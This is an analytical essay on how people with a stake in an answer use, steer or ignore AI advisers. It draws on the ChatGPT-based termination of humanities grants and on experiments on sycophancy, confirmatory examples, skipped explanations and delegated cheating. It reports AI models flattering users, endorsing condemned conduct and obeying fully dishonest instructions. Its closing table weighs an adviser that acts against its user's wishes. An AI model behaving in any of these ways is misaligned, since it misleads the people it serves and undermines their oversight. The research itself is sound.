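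A voluntary scheme would miss many of the people who most need it, because advisers who behaved more selfishly in a separate task were more likely to want to see the commission first. A compulsory scheme might reach them. The experimenters gave advisers their preferred order only three-quarters of the time. Among advisers who wanted to see the commission first, those who had to see the draw first were about 10 percentage points less likely to recommend the product that paid them. Good intentions were not enough to prevent bias, since advisers who asked to see the draw first but were shown the commission first were 9 points more likely to recommend the product that paid them than those who got the order they asked for.

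The stakes were very small. In the earlier version of the paper, raising them tenfold or a hundredfold did not significantly change the effect of the order, but only 110 people took part at the highest stakes. Other researchers registered a laboratory replication, *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, in April 2026.

An adviser who pays to see his commission first makes a deliberate choice while his judgment is still clear. If he understands what that choice is likely to do to his advice, he may be to blame even by Rosen's strict standard, however sincerely he believes his later recommendation.

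Delay does little to help a person who already knows what he stands to gain, as most powerful people do. The shipowner knows he owns the ship, but he can give the survey to someone who doesn't know which answer he wants, or even to someone who would prefer the opposite one. Dana describes an experiment in which people were more likely to solve a logic problem that most people get wrong when it tested a claim they did not want to believe, such as one implying that they would die young. A surveyor who would be glad to find rot is therefore likely to look for it properly, but the owner would then have reason to get a second opinion on whatever she found.

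## How could a motivated decision-maker use or ignore an obedient AI adviser?

Suppose three shipowners each consult the same AI adviser before sending an old ship to sea. The adviser is competent, so it can usually tell from surveys and repair records whether a hull is sound. It is also obedient, so it answers what the owner asks and does not act against his wishes, even to protect the passengers.

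One shipowner honestly but mistakenly trusts his ship because the last surveyor passed it, and he would want to know if the surveyor was wrong. He asks the AI adviser whether the ship is fit to sail, learns that nobody ever made the repairs listed in the file, and orders an overhaul. If he had been very confident, he might have needed more convincing, but each good answer would still have brought him closer to the truth. The adviser's obedience does no harm here because the owner wants what the passengers need.

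A deceitful owner who already knows that the ship is rotten has little use for the adviser's knowledge of hulls, but he can have it draft a reassuring letter to the emigrants. Krafton, a South Korean games company, did something similar. It had bought a studio and faced up to $250 million in further payments, depending on the studio's performance. *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying a $250 million* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Krafton's chief executive asked ChatGPT for a way out of the deal. According to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Reinstates CEO After AI-Aided Earnout Takeover* (2026), a Delaware court held in March 2026 that Krafton had dismissed three of the studio's executives on a pretext to avoid the payments. The court reinstated the studio's chief executive.

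Clifford's shipowner wants both safety and reassurance, and an obedient adviser can serve either wish. If he asks whether anything in the records should stop him from sailing, it will probably tell him about the rot. If he asks for reasons to trust the ship, it will mention the storms the ship has survived and its builders' good reputation. All of that may be true, so the adviser can help him deceive himself without saying anything false. Whether the passengers are safer depends on what he asks and which answers he heeds.

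### How good advice fails

The simplest failure is that the decision-maker never asks. Chilcot found that nobody in the British government had examined the possibility that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, and an adviser that waits for questions would not have raised it. Easy access to advice makes this failure harder to excuse, since someone who thought of the question and chose not to take ten seconds to type it looks wilfully ignorant. But the question may never occur to a motivated believer.

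He may also ask too narrow a question. Pentalpha's lawyer cleared its deep fryer because the company did not tell him that it had copied a competitor's. An AI adviser missing the same information could make the same mistake, and the company could then truthfully say that it had taken advice. Or he may ask a leading question, such as "Can you confirm that the new planking fixed the leak?" Kunda pointed out that people testing a hypothesis tend to look for cases that fit it, so the owner may think he is asking a fair question. The danger is greater if the adviser is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or balance.

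If the owner dislikes the answer, he can ask again. A human surveyor charges for each visit and would probably object to a third one. With a chatbot, the owner can reword the question, add a detail or start a new conversation, and he may have a good reason each time, such as a new pump that the adviser overlooked. The pattern is suspicious only if he never thinks of a missing detail after hearing that the ship is safe.

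Or he can hear the answer and discount it. AI systems make mistakes, and this one has never seen the ship, so he always has a reason to doubt what it tells him. The reason may even be a good one, because someone with strong grounds for trusting a ship can reasonably doubt a report against it, as the example of the unknown surveyor showed. His doubt is motivated if he would have accepted the opposite answer from the same adviser on the same records.

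Finally, he can decide first and have the adviser write the justification. Building the case himself would take effort and might expose its weak points to him. If an adviser's ready-made arguments cut the manager's burden of denial in the earlier example from 20 to 5, denial would be worthwhile even for people with much less self-respect to lose. The figures are invented, but the direction of the effect seems right. A polished memo may also persuade his colleagues, and he can then take their agreement as further evidence that he was right.

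### What a "safe" answer is worth

Some of this damage is easy to calculate. Suppose a principal thinks a plan is 70% likely to be safe, and his adviser is right 90% of the time, whether the plan is safe or not. He asks one neutral question and the adviser answers "safe". By Bayes' rule, the chance that the plan is safe is now:

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 95%

Now suppose his questions are leading, so that the adviser answers "safe" for 40% of unsafe plans instead of 10%. Its answers about safe plans stay the same. He also asks up to three times and stops at the first "safe". A safe plan will almost certainly get a "safe" at some point (1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%), but so will most unsafe ones (1 − 0.6³ = 78.4%). The chance that an approved plan is safe is therefore:

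(0.7 × 0.999) / (0.7 × 0.999 + 0.3 × 0.784) ≈ 75%

The principal, who treats the last answer as if it were the reply to a single neutral question, still believes 95%. Either habit does some harm alone, but they do much more together:

| How he asks | Unsafe plans that get a "safe" | Correct chance of safety after a "safe" | What he believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question, once | 10% | 95% | 95% |
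| Neutral question, up to three times | 27% | 90% | 95% |
| Leading question, once | 40% | 84% | 95% |
| Leading question, up to three times | 78% | 75% | 95% |

The 75% is right for someone, such as a board member, who knows how the principal asks but sees only the final answer. For the principal, who also knows how many attempts he needed, the correct figure is 84% if the first answer was "safe", 47% if he got one "unsafe" first, and 13% if he got two. So his error is largest when he had to ask the most times to get the answer he wanted.

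Such an adviser can be worse than none. If 30 of 100 plans like this one are unsafe, a cautious principal who goes ahead only when he is at least 90% sure a plan is safe will approve none without an adviser. If he asks one neutral question per plan, he approves 66, of which 3 are unsafe. If he asks leading questions and keeps asking, he approves about 93, of which nearly 24 are unsafe. A bolder principal, who would have gone ahead at 70% anyway, still gains a little, because the adviser doesn't call about 6 of the unsafe plans "safe" even on the third attempt.

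The calculation assumes that the answers are independent once we know whether the plan is safe. But answers from a single AI system, working from the same records, will often share the same mistakes. If the adviser always repeats its first answer, asking again leaves the correct figure at 84%. If it repeats itself for half of all plans and answers afresh each time for the rest, the figure is about 79%. Correlated answers therefore limit the harm from someone who keeps asking until he gets the answer he wants.

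Asking an AI three times as a precaution adds no assurance if the later answers only copy the first. If one "safe" answer to a neutral question justifies 95% confidence, three independent ones would justify more than 99.9%, but three copies of the same answer still justify only 95%. Consulting several AI products may not solve this if their makers trained them on much the same material.

Answers can also depend on each other because the adviser learns what the principal wants. Suppose that each time he objects, the adviser becomes readier to agree, and its chance of calling an unsafe plan safe rises from 40% to 60% and then to 80%. About 95% of unsafe plans will then be called safe at least once in three answers. The principal should therefore put the probability that an approved plan is safe at 71%, barely above the 70% he started with.

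Discounting unwelcome answers distorts his judgment even when he asks one neutral question. An answer of "unsafe" should lower his confidence that it is safe from 70% to 21%. If he treats unwelcome answers as if the adviser were right only 60% of the time, his confidence falls only to 61%, and he may feel that he has listened because he has changed his mind a little.

### The humanities grants

Judge McMahon's opinion in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026) describes government officials who relied on a chatbot when they ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, in April 2025. The grants came from the Endowment, a US government agency that funds research and teaching in the humanities. President Trump had ordered agencies to end programmes connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and the Endowment's staff had rated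 its recent grants for any such connection.

Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Trump had created, then took over. One of them, Justin Fox, went back to the grants that the staff had marked as unrelated to DEI. He pasted each grant's short description into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He instructed it to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No" and to use fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither official read the grant applications.

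ChatGPT linked DEI to a whaling museum's new exhibit, an edition of ancient Rome's laws and recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. It marked a project on Chinese American veterans as DEI but cleared one on veterans in West Texas. McMahon remarked that it would "hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred that the officials were looking for reasons to end grants, and had supplied them. She suggested this as a possible explanation but did not make it a finding.

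The wording could have produced many of these results even if the AI had no tendency to give agreeable answers. Almost any project in the humanities relates "at all" to some culture or group, and a reply of under 120 characters leaves little room to say that the connection is trivial. The question also left out most of what mattered, including Congress's instruction that the Endowment support work reflecting the culture of minority and tribal communities. Under that instruction, a link to such a community could be a reason to fund a project. McMahon saw no indication that either official had read the law containing it. Sidley's *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense*, a law firm's commentary on the case, concludes that organisations may need to control who writes such prompts and how others review them.

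Fox used the same prompt for each grant, so he was not rewording a question until the answer changed. But he used ChatGPT for a second opinion on grants that the staff had cleared, and he testified that he was looking for more grants to end. Only a "yes" could change a grant's status, by adding it to the list of grants to end. Rechecking only one kind of answer can be sensible, as when a hospital repeats negative tests for a dangerous disease, but it also produces more false alarms, which someone then has to catch.

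Nobody had told Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, that ChatGPT wrote the explanations on the list. He objected that there was no justification for ending a grant if its explanation showed no DEI component, but the two officials rejected his recommendation. McMahon found no evidence that they had meaningfully reviewed ChatGPT's explanations, and the government could not point to one case in which Fox had disagreed with an explanation and spared the grant.

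The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon rejected this because the officials had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. She ruled that the terminations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She also found that the terminations were meant to suppress a disfavoured viewpoint.

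That finding concerns the officials' aims and does not settle whether they believed the labels. Fox testified that he agreed with some of them, including the one on a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War, because the film focused on "a singular race". The ruling did not depend on his sincerity, since ending a grant for its perceived viewpoint was unlawful whether or not the label made sense. An honestly mistaken official, a motivated one and a deceitful one could all have produced the same spreadsheet. The case is therefore good evidence of how a badly framed question and a lack of review can turn a chatbot's answers into official reasons, but it can't be counted as an example of motivated belief.

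### Cheap, private and patient advice

The features that make an AI adviser easy to misuse could also make it unusually good at correcting people. A manager who admits doubts about his own project to a colleague may lose standing, and the colleague may repeat what he said. He can raise the same doubts with an AI adviser at any hour, before he has taken a position in front of others, which would give him more reason to deny the problem.

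A decision-maker can also easily ask an AI adviser to argue the other side whenever he wants. In seconds, it could produce the kind of list of weaknesses that helped the litigants in Babcock and colleagues' study. But those litigants wrote their own lists, and did so because the experimenters told them to. A decision-maker has to think of asking for a list, and reading the adviser's may not affect him as much as writing his own.

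Patience may be the adviser's most useful quality. A colleague who has raised the same objection four times will probably give up, or lose his temper and turn the argument into a contest. An AI adviser can answer each new excuse calmly, and the principal can give way gradually and in private. If people need a plausible justification to hold a motivated belief, as Kunda argued, an adviser that keeps rebutting the justification should make the belief harder to keep. But the principal has to stay in the conversation, and he can end it whenever he likes.

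Cheap, private advice is not enough for everyone. People who refuse free, anonymous tests for Huntington's disease are afraid of the result rather than of looking foolish in front of a colleague, and a private adviser would deliver the same result. Private advice should therefore help a manager who fears losing face more than it helps a shipowner who can't bear to find out that he needs a new ship.

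An adviser also needs good information. Officials in the Great Leap Forward had reason to fear telling Mao the truth. An AI adviser would not have had that fear, but it would have relied on their inflated harvest reports. It might have noticed, as a competent agronomist would, that some of the claimed yields were impossible, without being able to tell how much grain there was.

Conversations with an AI system are also not reliably private. In the humanities case, the government at first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. Its use was discovered after the judge ordered a fuller search, and her opinion quotes the prompt and dozens of the answers. Sidley advises companies to assume from the start that they may have to disclose such records in litigation. An executive who takes that advice has a reason not to type "Is this product dangerous?", and perhaps a reason to ask questions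 whose answers will look good in court.

Experiments on how people with a stake in the answer respond to AI advice can help show which of these effects is stronger. The answer may vary even for the same person. A shipowner might question the adviser closely about a ship he is thinking of buying, but seek only reassurance about one he already owns.

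## How do people respond to AI advice when they have a stake in the answer?

Many experiments on AI advice study people who lean towards an answer but don't necessarily have a stake in it. Someone who leans towards buying shares can change his mind for free, whereas Clifford's shipowner would have to pay to overhaul his ship. These experiments are still relevant, because a motivated believer also leans towards an answer when he asks for advice, and a chatbot that strengthens every leaning will strengthen his. But experiments that pay people for a particular outcome come closer to his situation.

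### Chats that drew choices together

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether talking to a chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already lean. Each of their 1,510 American participants made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest, how much tax somebody owes, and how much of $3 to give to a stranger. After reading about a decision, participants said which way they were leaning. In a third of cases, they then decided without chatting. In the rest, they first chatted for up to four minutes with GPT-5.2 or the older GPT-4o. Half of these chats used a chatbot set up to resemble ChatGPT, and half used one with an added instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning.

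On average, 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised in a conversation supported the user's leaning. Even so, chatting with it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without a chat, their choices differed by about 1.03 standard deviations. After a chat, the difference was about a fifth smaller (by 0.22 standard deviations), and both groups had moved by similar amounts.

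Few experts expected this result. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and 82.3% predicted that the chats would drive choices further apart. Only six people predicted both that the ordinary chatbot would draw choices together and that making it more sycophantic would work against that effect.

This is probably because 38% of the considerations the chatbot raised went against the user's leaning, and someone deciding alone may not have thought of them. On questions with a right answer, people who had chatted made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller. The extra-sycophantic chatbot, 77% of whose considerations were supportive, did almost nothing to draw choices together. It should have drawn them together even more than the ordinary chatbot did if people were merely reacting against flattery. It also made people surer of their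 decisions than the ordinary chatbot did while apparently improving their accuracy less, which would serve a motivated decision-maker badly.

The 0.22 figure is probably a little high. Three of the thirty decisions were yes-or-no choices. Someone who already leans towards "yes" can only keep that answer or switch to "no", so anything that makes people less predictable will look like moderation. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced these choices with a measure of how certain people were, the effect fell to about 0.13.

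Some of the decisions set a person's own pay against somebody else's, and chats made people's choices converge about as much in moral decisions as in others. This is encouraging, but the measure counts both people who meant to keep the $3 and became more generous, and people who meant to give it away and became less so. Only the first group resembles decision-makers biased by their own interests.

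### Flattery compared with disapproval

A study of personal conflicts seems to point the other way. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one that traced bankers' homes) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. The disputes came from an online forum whose users had judged the person to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

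After reading sycophantic replies, people rated themselves as more clearly in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.04 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or put things right, by 0.49 points in the real disputes. In their messages to the other person, 50% of participants who had read sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read disapproving ones.

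The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Conlon and Schwardmann compared the sycophantic chatbot with no chat, while Cheng and colleagues compared it with a chatbot that disapproved. Cheng and colleagues' figures for the real conflicts imply an average rating of about 4.2 after disapproval and 5.2 after flattery, but they didn't measure ratings without advice. If people would have given 4.2 without advice, flattery accounts for the whole difference, whereas if they would have given 5.2, disapproval does. People who remember a quarrel often begin by thinking they were right, so their rating without advice may well be towards the upper end. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison and explain that participants tended to read "neutral" replies as approval.

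Conlon and Schwardmann also made a comparison closer to this one, between their two chatbots. Choices stayed about 0.18 standard deviations further apart after the extra-sycophantic chatbot than after the ordinary one. Both studies found that a more sycophantic chatbot leaves people closer to where they started. Only Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether an ordinary chatbot is worse than none.

| Study | What people used | What it was compared with | Result |
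|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary chatbot | No chat | Opposing choices 0.22 standard deviations closer |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Extra-sycophantic chatbot | No chat | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Extra-sycophantic chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | Opposing choices about 0.18 standard deviations further apart |
| Cheng and colleagues | Sycophantic chatbot | Disapproving chatbot | 1.04 points surer of being right about a real conflict |

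Conlon and Schwardmann had the better comparison group, but few people's self-respect depends on a tax calculation. The participants in Cheng and colleagues' live chats were defending their own conduct, which is much closer to what a motivated decision-maker such as a shipowner or a minister does. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or self-image is involved. They cite a study by Rathje and colleagues of four polarised political issues, in which standard chatbots did not affect people's attitudes but explicitly sycophantic ones sometimes did.

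Some people who grew more confident that they were right in their real disputes may have had good reason to. No crowd had judged those disputes, whereas in the imagined ones a crowd had at least sided against the participant.

The studies' findings also differ on whether people like sycophancy. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. Perhaps people prefer approval to disapproval but don't want more approval than ordinary chatbots already give.

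### Examples chosen to fit a guess

A chatbot can mislead people even when they don't want to believe anything in particular. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people who see 2-4-6 guess something narrower, such as even numbers going up by two. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and said how sure they were, and then a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them another example.

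Batista and Griffiths use Bayes' rule to explain the danger of sycophantic chatbots. Someone who sees an example *d* should multiply their belief in each hypothesis, p(h), by p(d|h), the chance of seeing that example if the hypothesis is true. This works if the examples come from the true rule, but a sycophantic chatbot draws them from p(d|h*), where h* is the user's own guess.

Suppose a person thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers going up by two" or "any even numbers", and suppose the broader rule would produce a sequence going up by two only one time in ten. Seeing 8-10-12 raises his confidence in the narrow rule from 50% to 91%, and another such sequence raises it to 99%. But if the chatbot picks sequences to fit his guess, it would have shown him these whichever rule was true, so his confidence should still be 50%.

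The results fitted this account:

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that obeyed the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot did about as badly as one instructed to confirm every guess. More people dropped out before the final confidence rating in the random group than in the others, so the exact figures are less certain, but the gap between 29.5% and 5.9% is large.

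An ordinary chatbot made people more accurate in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, where it could often provide useful information, such as how to work through a tax table. In the number game, it mainly supplied examples that the participant's guess suggested, which made the answer harder to find.

Batista and Griffiths point out that their account requires no motivated reasoning by the user. Motivated belief can therefore be hard to diagnose. If an executive finishes a long conversation with a chatbot certain of a mistaken idea, he may have wanted to believe it, or he may have updated sensibly on examples he wrongly took to be a fair sample.

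Tone seems to matter less than content. In the number game, a separate group used a chatbot that was told to praise their thinking but not which examples to give. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, no fewer than with the standard chatbot. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm, human-like style made no clear difference to people's judgments of their own conduct. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. A chatbot that stops flattering users but still selects evidence to suit them would therefore remain a poor adviser.

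### How sycophantic current models are

Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Given 2,000 forum posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the writer's conduct in 51% of cases. They also endorsed, on average, 47% of several thousand statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The forum result looks especially bad because the researchers chose only posts that the crowd had condemned, but these are the cases in which a person most needs to hear disagreement.

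Conlon and Schwardmann sent the 60 standard opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the leaning than against it. About 65% of the models were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the extra-sycophantic one. Sycophancy rose slightly among models released since 2024, but the rise was small enough to be chance.

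These measurements cover models released up to May 2026, and later ones may behave differently. The two methods also measure different faults, because a chatbot could give mostly supportive arguments without endorsing a decision, or endorse one after listing several objections. The openings in Conlon and Schwardmann's test were mild, along the lines of "I'm leaning toward committing to more jobs". An executive who has staked his career on a project would probably write more insistently.

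### Believing an AI that agrees

People also judge an AI's findings by whether they fit what they already think. In three experiments with 804 participants, Liu and Moore (2025, *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*) described a reliable AI system that had detected an unusual pattern in somebody's decisions. In one version, a loan manager was rejecting an unusually high share of mortgage applications from same-sex couples. In another, a judge was ruling unusually often against companies accused of pollution. Participants said whether they would act on the finding and whether they considered the AI trustworthy and fair.

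In the final experiment, participants who were one standard deviation more supportive of LGBTQ+ rights were about 0.2 standard deviations more willing to suspend the official when the finding matched liberal concerns. When it matched conservative concerns, their support for those rights made almost no difference. The pattern for environmental protection was similar. Liu and Moore controlled for general attitudes to AI, so those attitudes could not explain the results. They had expected the effect to be stronger among conservatives, but in the first two experiments, whose samples leaned left, it was stronger among liberals.

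Believing an AI more readily when it agrees with you can be reasonable, as Liu and Moore acknowledge and as the example of the unknown surveyor showed. Willingness to act depends on values as well as beliefs. A participant could accept that a judge often rules against polluters but see no reason to investigate. The experiments therefore show that an AI's reputation for objectivity does not settle arguments, but they are weak evidence that people's wishes distorted their beliefs.

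One study suggests that people may welcome disagreement if it comes in the right form. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, first measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire. The participants then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers, and said which adviser they would want to ask. Suppose somebody who puts family first is wondering whether to accept a promotion or keep more time free for his children:

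| Adviser | What it would say | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Shares his values but opposes the decision they suggest | Take the promotion, because the money will help you care for your children | 40% |
| Shares his values and supports the decision | Keep the family time, because being present is how you care for them | 31% |
| Supports the decision for reasons he doesn't share | Keep the family time, because it leaves you free for a bigger job later | 29% |

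Park and colleagues inferred each participant's "preferred" decision from the questionnaire and never asked participants what they would do. A devoted parent may sensibly want the promotion, so some of the 40% may have chosen an adviser who agreed with them. The result therefore doesn't establish that people want an adviser who challenges them on their own terms. Participants also chose between replies without having to act on one, so the study cannot show whether the advice changed anybody's mind.

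The preference also faded when participants considered using the advisers for new tasks, where they could not see the replies beforehand. They declined all the advisers in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, and in 38% when it would act for them. People who held one value much more strongly than its rival were more likely to refuse to consult any adviser, though this was an exploratory result from a small sample. If the same is true of people with strong convictions at work, those who most need a second opinion may be among the least likely to ask for one.

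### Loan officers who skipped the explanation

In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Alex Chan (2026), an economist at Harvard Business School, had people act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. He gave some of them a financial stake. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, reports that 2,512 people took part and that the borrowers were unemployed. In each pair of borrowers, an AI system rated one as having less than a 10% chance of default and the other as having more than a 90% chance. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and fund both.

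Some participants earned a fixed bonus, and others earned one only if the loan was repaid. The bonuses were $0.50 and $1.00, according to Altiorem's research summary, *Preference for explainable AI*. Many participants could choose whether to see the AI's risk ratings and whether to see an explanation of them. The explanation could reveal that the AI had counted a borrower's race or gender against them.

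*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of people chose to see the ratings, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager to see the ratings. But when the choice drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation.

A dislike of reading explanations would not account for this pattern. Chan's (2025) preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, included a version that replaced the borrowers' race and gender with whether their phone numbers were odd or even. In that version, the difference between the two pay groups almost disappeared.

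Chan interprets the result as wilful ignorance. A less damning possibility is that people paid for repayment had already decided to follow the AI and so had no use for information about fairness. The version with phone numbers can't settle which interpretation is right, because phone numbers would not reveal unfairness to anyone and the two groups would have behaved alike either way. But participants who learned that the AI had penalised non-White or female borrowers were more likely to override it. So for at least some people, the explanation could have changed the decision, and skipping it let them make the profitable choice without discomfort.

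Chan let other participants give up a little money to reduce the bonus of someone who had followed the biased recommendation. According to Altiorem, the penalties were about 50% larger for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender had affected the recommendation.

But some people ignore an explanation without having a motive to. In a separate experiment, Chan removed the question of fairness and asked people how much they would pay for an explanation that could help them predict whether a borrower had repaid. An AI had rated the borrower high-risk, perhaps because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants then learned that the borrower had spent those two years studying for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if it showed that the gap was the reason for the rating, they could discount the rating. Yet the amount they would pay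 fell by 25.6%. It rose by 23.7% when Chan walked them through the reasoning. So a manager who never opens an AI's explanation may be avoiding something, or may not see what the explanation would add.

Chan's loan officers earned more by predicting repayment correctly, so they welcomed the AI's prediction, and only its explanation was awkward, whereas for the shipowner the prediction itself is the bad news. The study therefore suggests that people with a stake will use an AI for the facts that earn them money and leave the rest unread, but it doesn't show what they do when they dread the main answer.

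### Delegating the dishonest part

People can also use an obedient AI to avoid spelling out what they want. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave people tasks in which they could earn more by cheating and let them instruct a machine to do the work. Across the project, more than 8,000 people took part in 13 studies. In the main task, people saw the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. Neuroscience News' *When Machines Become Our Moral Loophole*, which reprints an account from the Max Planck Institute, gives the share who stayed honest:

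| How people reported the roll | Stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Reported it themselves | 95% |
| Told a machine exactly what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose honest or dishonest data to train a machine | About half |
| Set a machine's goal on a scale from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

People cheated more when they gave vaguer instructions. The types of instruction are not quite equivalent, because someone who writes "report a six" when the die shows a two has plainly asked for a lie, while someone who moves a slider slightly towards profit may not see it as asking for one. But the comfort of not having to see it that way probably explains much of the increase in cheating.

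Nobody can sincerely believe that a two is a six, so these participants were not engaged in motivated reasoning about the die. Those who wrote dishonest rules were being deceitful, while those who set a goal and left the machine to work out the means were often closer to wilful ignorance. An executive could do the same by asking an AI adviser for the strongest case for going ahead. He would not have told it to mislead anyone, and he might never check whether it had.

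Later studies in the project compared AI systems with human agents. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked human agents to, so some of the temptation may come from delegation itself. The agents differed more clearly in how often they obeyed. Given a fully dishonest instruction in the die task, GPT-4 complied 93% of the time and human agents 42%. In a tax-evasion game, the figures were 61% and 26%. Human agents who refused gave up a bonus.

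The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* also stresses that machines are often more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. The systems tested, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard was a line in the user's prompt that explicitly forbade cheating in that task, which a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add.

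### Shifting the blame

People who make a bad decision after taking an AI's advice can blame the AI. Mengchen Dong and Konrad Bocian reported in 2024 that people assign more blame to an AI when they judge their own wrongdoing than when they judge somebody else's. If people held a consistent view of how much responsibility an AI bears, they should blame it equally in both cases. The difference suggests that they adopt whichever view excuses them.

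Liu and Moore cite this work to support a related idea, that advice matching what a person already wanted can seem to license the act and so shift responsibility to the AI. The government argued similarly in the humanities grants case that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination, although lawyers may make an argument without believing it. Expecting to share the blame could also affect the original decision. If a manager expects to tell himself later that the AI approved the plan, he loses less self-respect by going ahead, so in Bénabou and Tirole's terms he has less need to deny the risk. He might then take the risk knowingly, or come to believe that the AI made the decision.

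### What nobody here has tested

None of these studies examined senior decision-makers with large and lasting interests in the answer. The bonus in Chan's study was about a dollar. Participants in Köbis and colleagues' study had a stake in a die roll for a few minutes. The people in Cheng and colleagues' live chats had a more lasting interest because they were defending their own past behaviour, but they weren't running an organisation and had no money at stake.

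A study described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy gave managers and executives 20 minutes to check up to five documents containing errors. The researchers told them that the author was an AI tool, a human colleague called Alex, or an "AI team member" called Alex-3. The label made little difference overall. But the participants were checking other people's work, and nothing suggests that they stood to gain from missing the errors.

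Larger stakes could make a person either more eager to hear accurate advice or more inclined to deny it, as in Bénabou and Tirole's model. The AI experiments don't show which effect would be stronger, because none of them gave people a reason to want a particular false answer and then compared those who consulted an AI with those who didn't.

A company could run such a test on its own projects. Each manager would privately forecast the success of his own project and a colleague's, with a reward for accuracy, and a random half of the managers would consult an AI adviser first. Suppose that, without the AI, managers gave their own projects an 80% chance of success on average, while colleagues gave the same projects 60%. If the AI lowered the managers' figure for their own projects to 70% and left the colleagues' figure unchanged, it would probably be correcting wishful thinking. If the managers'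 figure rose to 90%, the AI would probably be adding to their wishful thinking. Managers often know more about their own projects than colleagues do, so the company would also have to wait to see how many of the projects succeeded.

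## Should an AI adviser do more than obey such a person?

An AI adviser can be more or less independent of the person it serves. The least independent kind answers only what he asks. A more independent kind also volunteers the strongest evidence against his plan. A third kind also refuses to help with seriously harmful plans, but leaves him free to carry them out alone. The most independent kind acts on its own values against his wishes, for example by reporting the shipowner to the harbour authorities.

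| Design | Honest principal | Motivated principal | Deceitful principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only what he asks | Helps if he thinks of the right question | Can supply reasons for what he already believes | Does his drafting for him |
| Volunteers contrary evidence | Corrects mistakes he had not thought to check | Shows him the bad news, which he can still explain away | Tells him what he already knows |
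| Refuses seriously harmful work | Rarely matters, unless the adviser is mistaken | Denies him a ready-made justification | Slows him down, unless he hides his purpose |
| Acts on its own values | Overrides someone who would have listened | Can stop him, rightly or wrongly | Can stop him, if it learns the truth |

If the adviser volunteers evidence, the motivated shipowner can no longer avoid bad news simply by never asking or by asking too narrowly. A clear summary of the evidence should also make denial harder to keep up, though nobody has measured by how much. The owner can tell the adviser to stop, and an obedient one will. But switching off the warnings is a deliberate step to avoid learning something, much like those the Supreme Court looked for in *Global-Tech*, and it can leave a record, which merely ceasing to think about his doubts would not.

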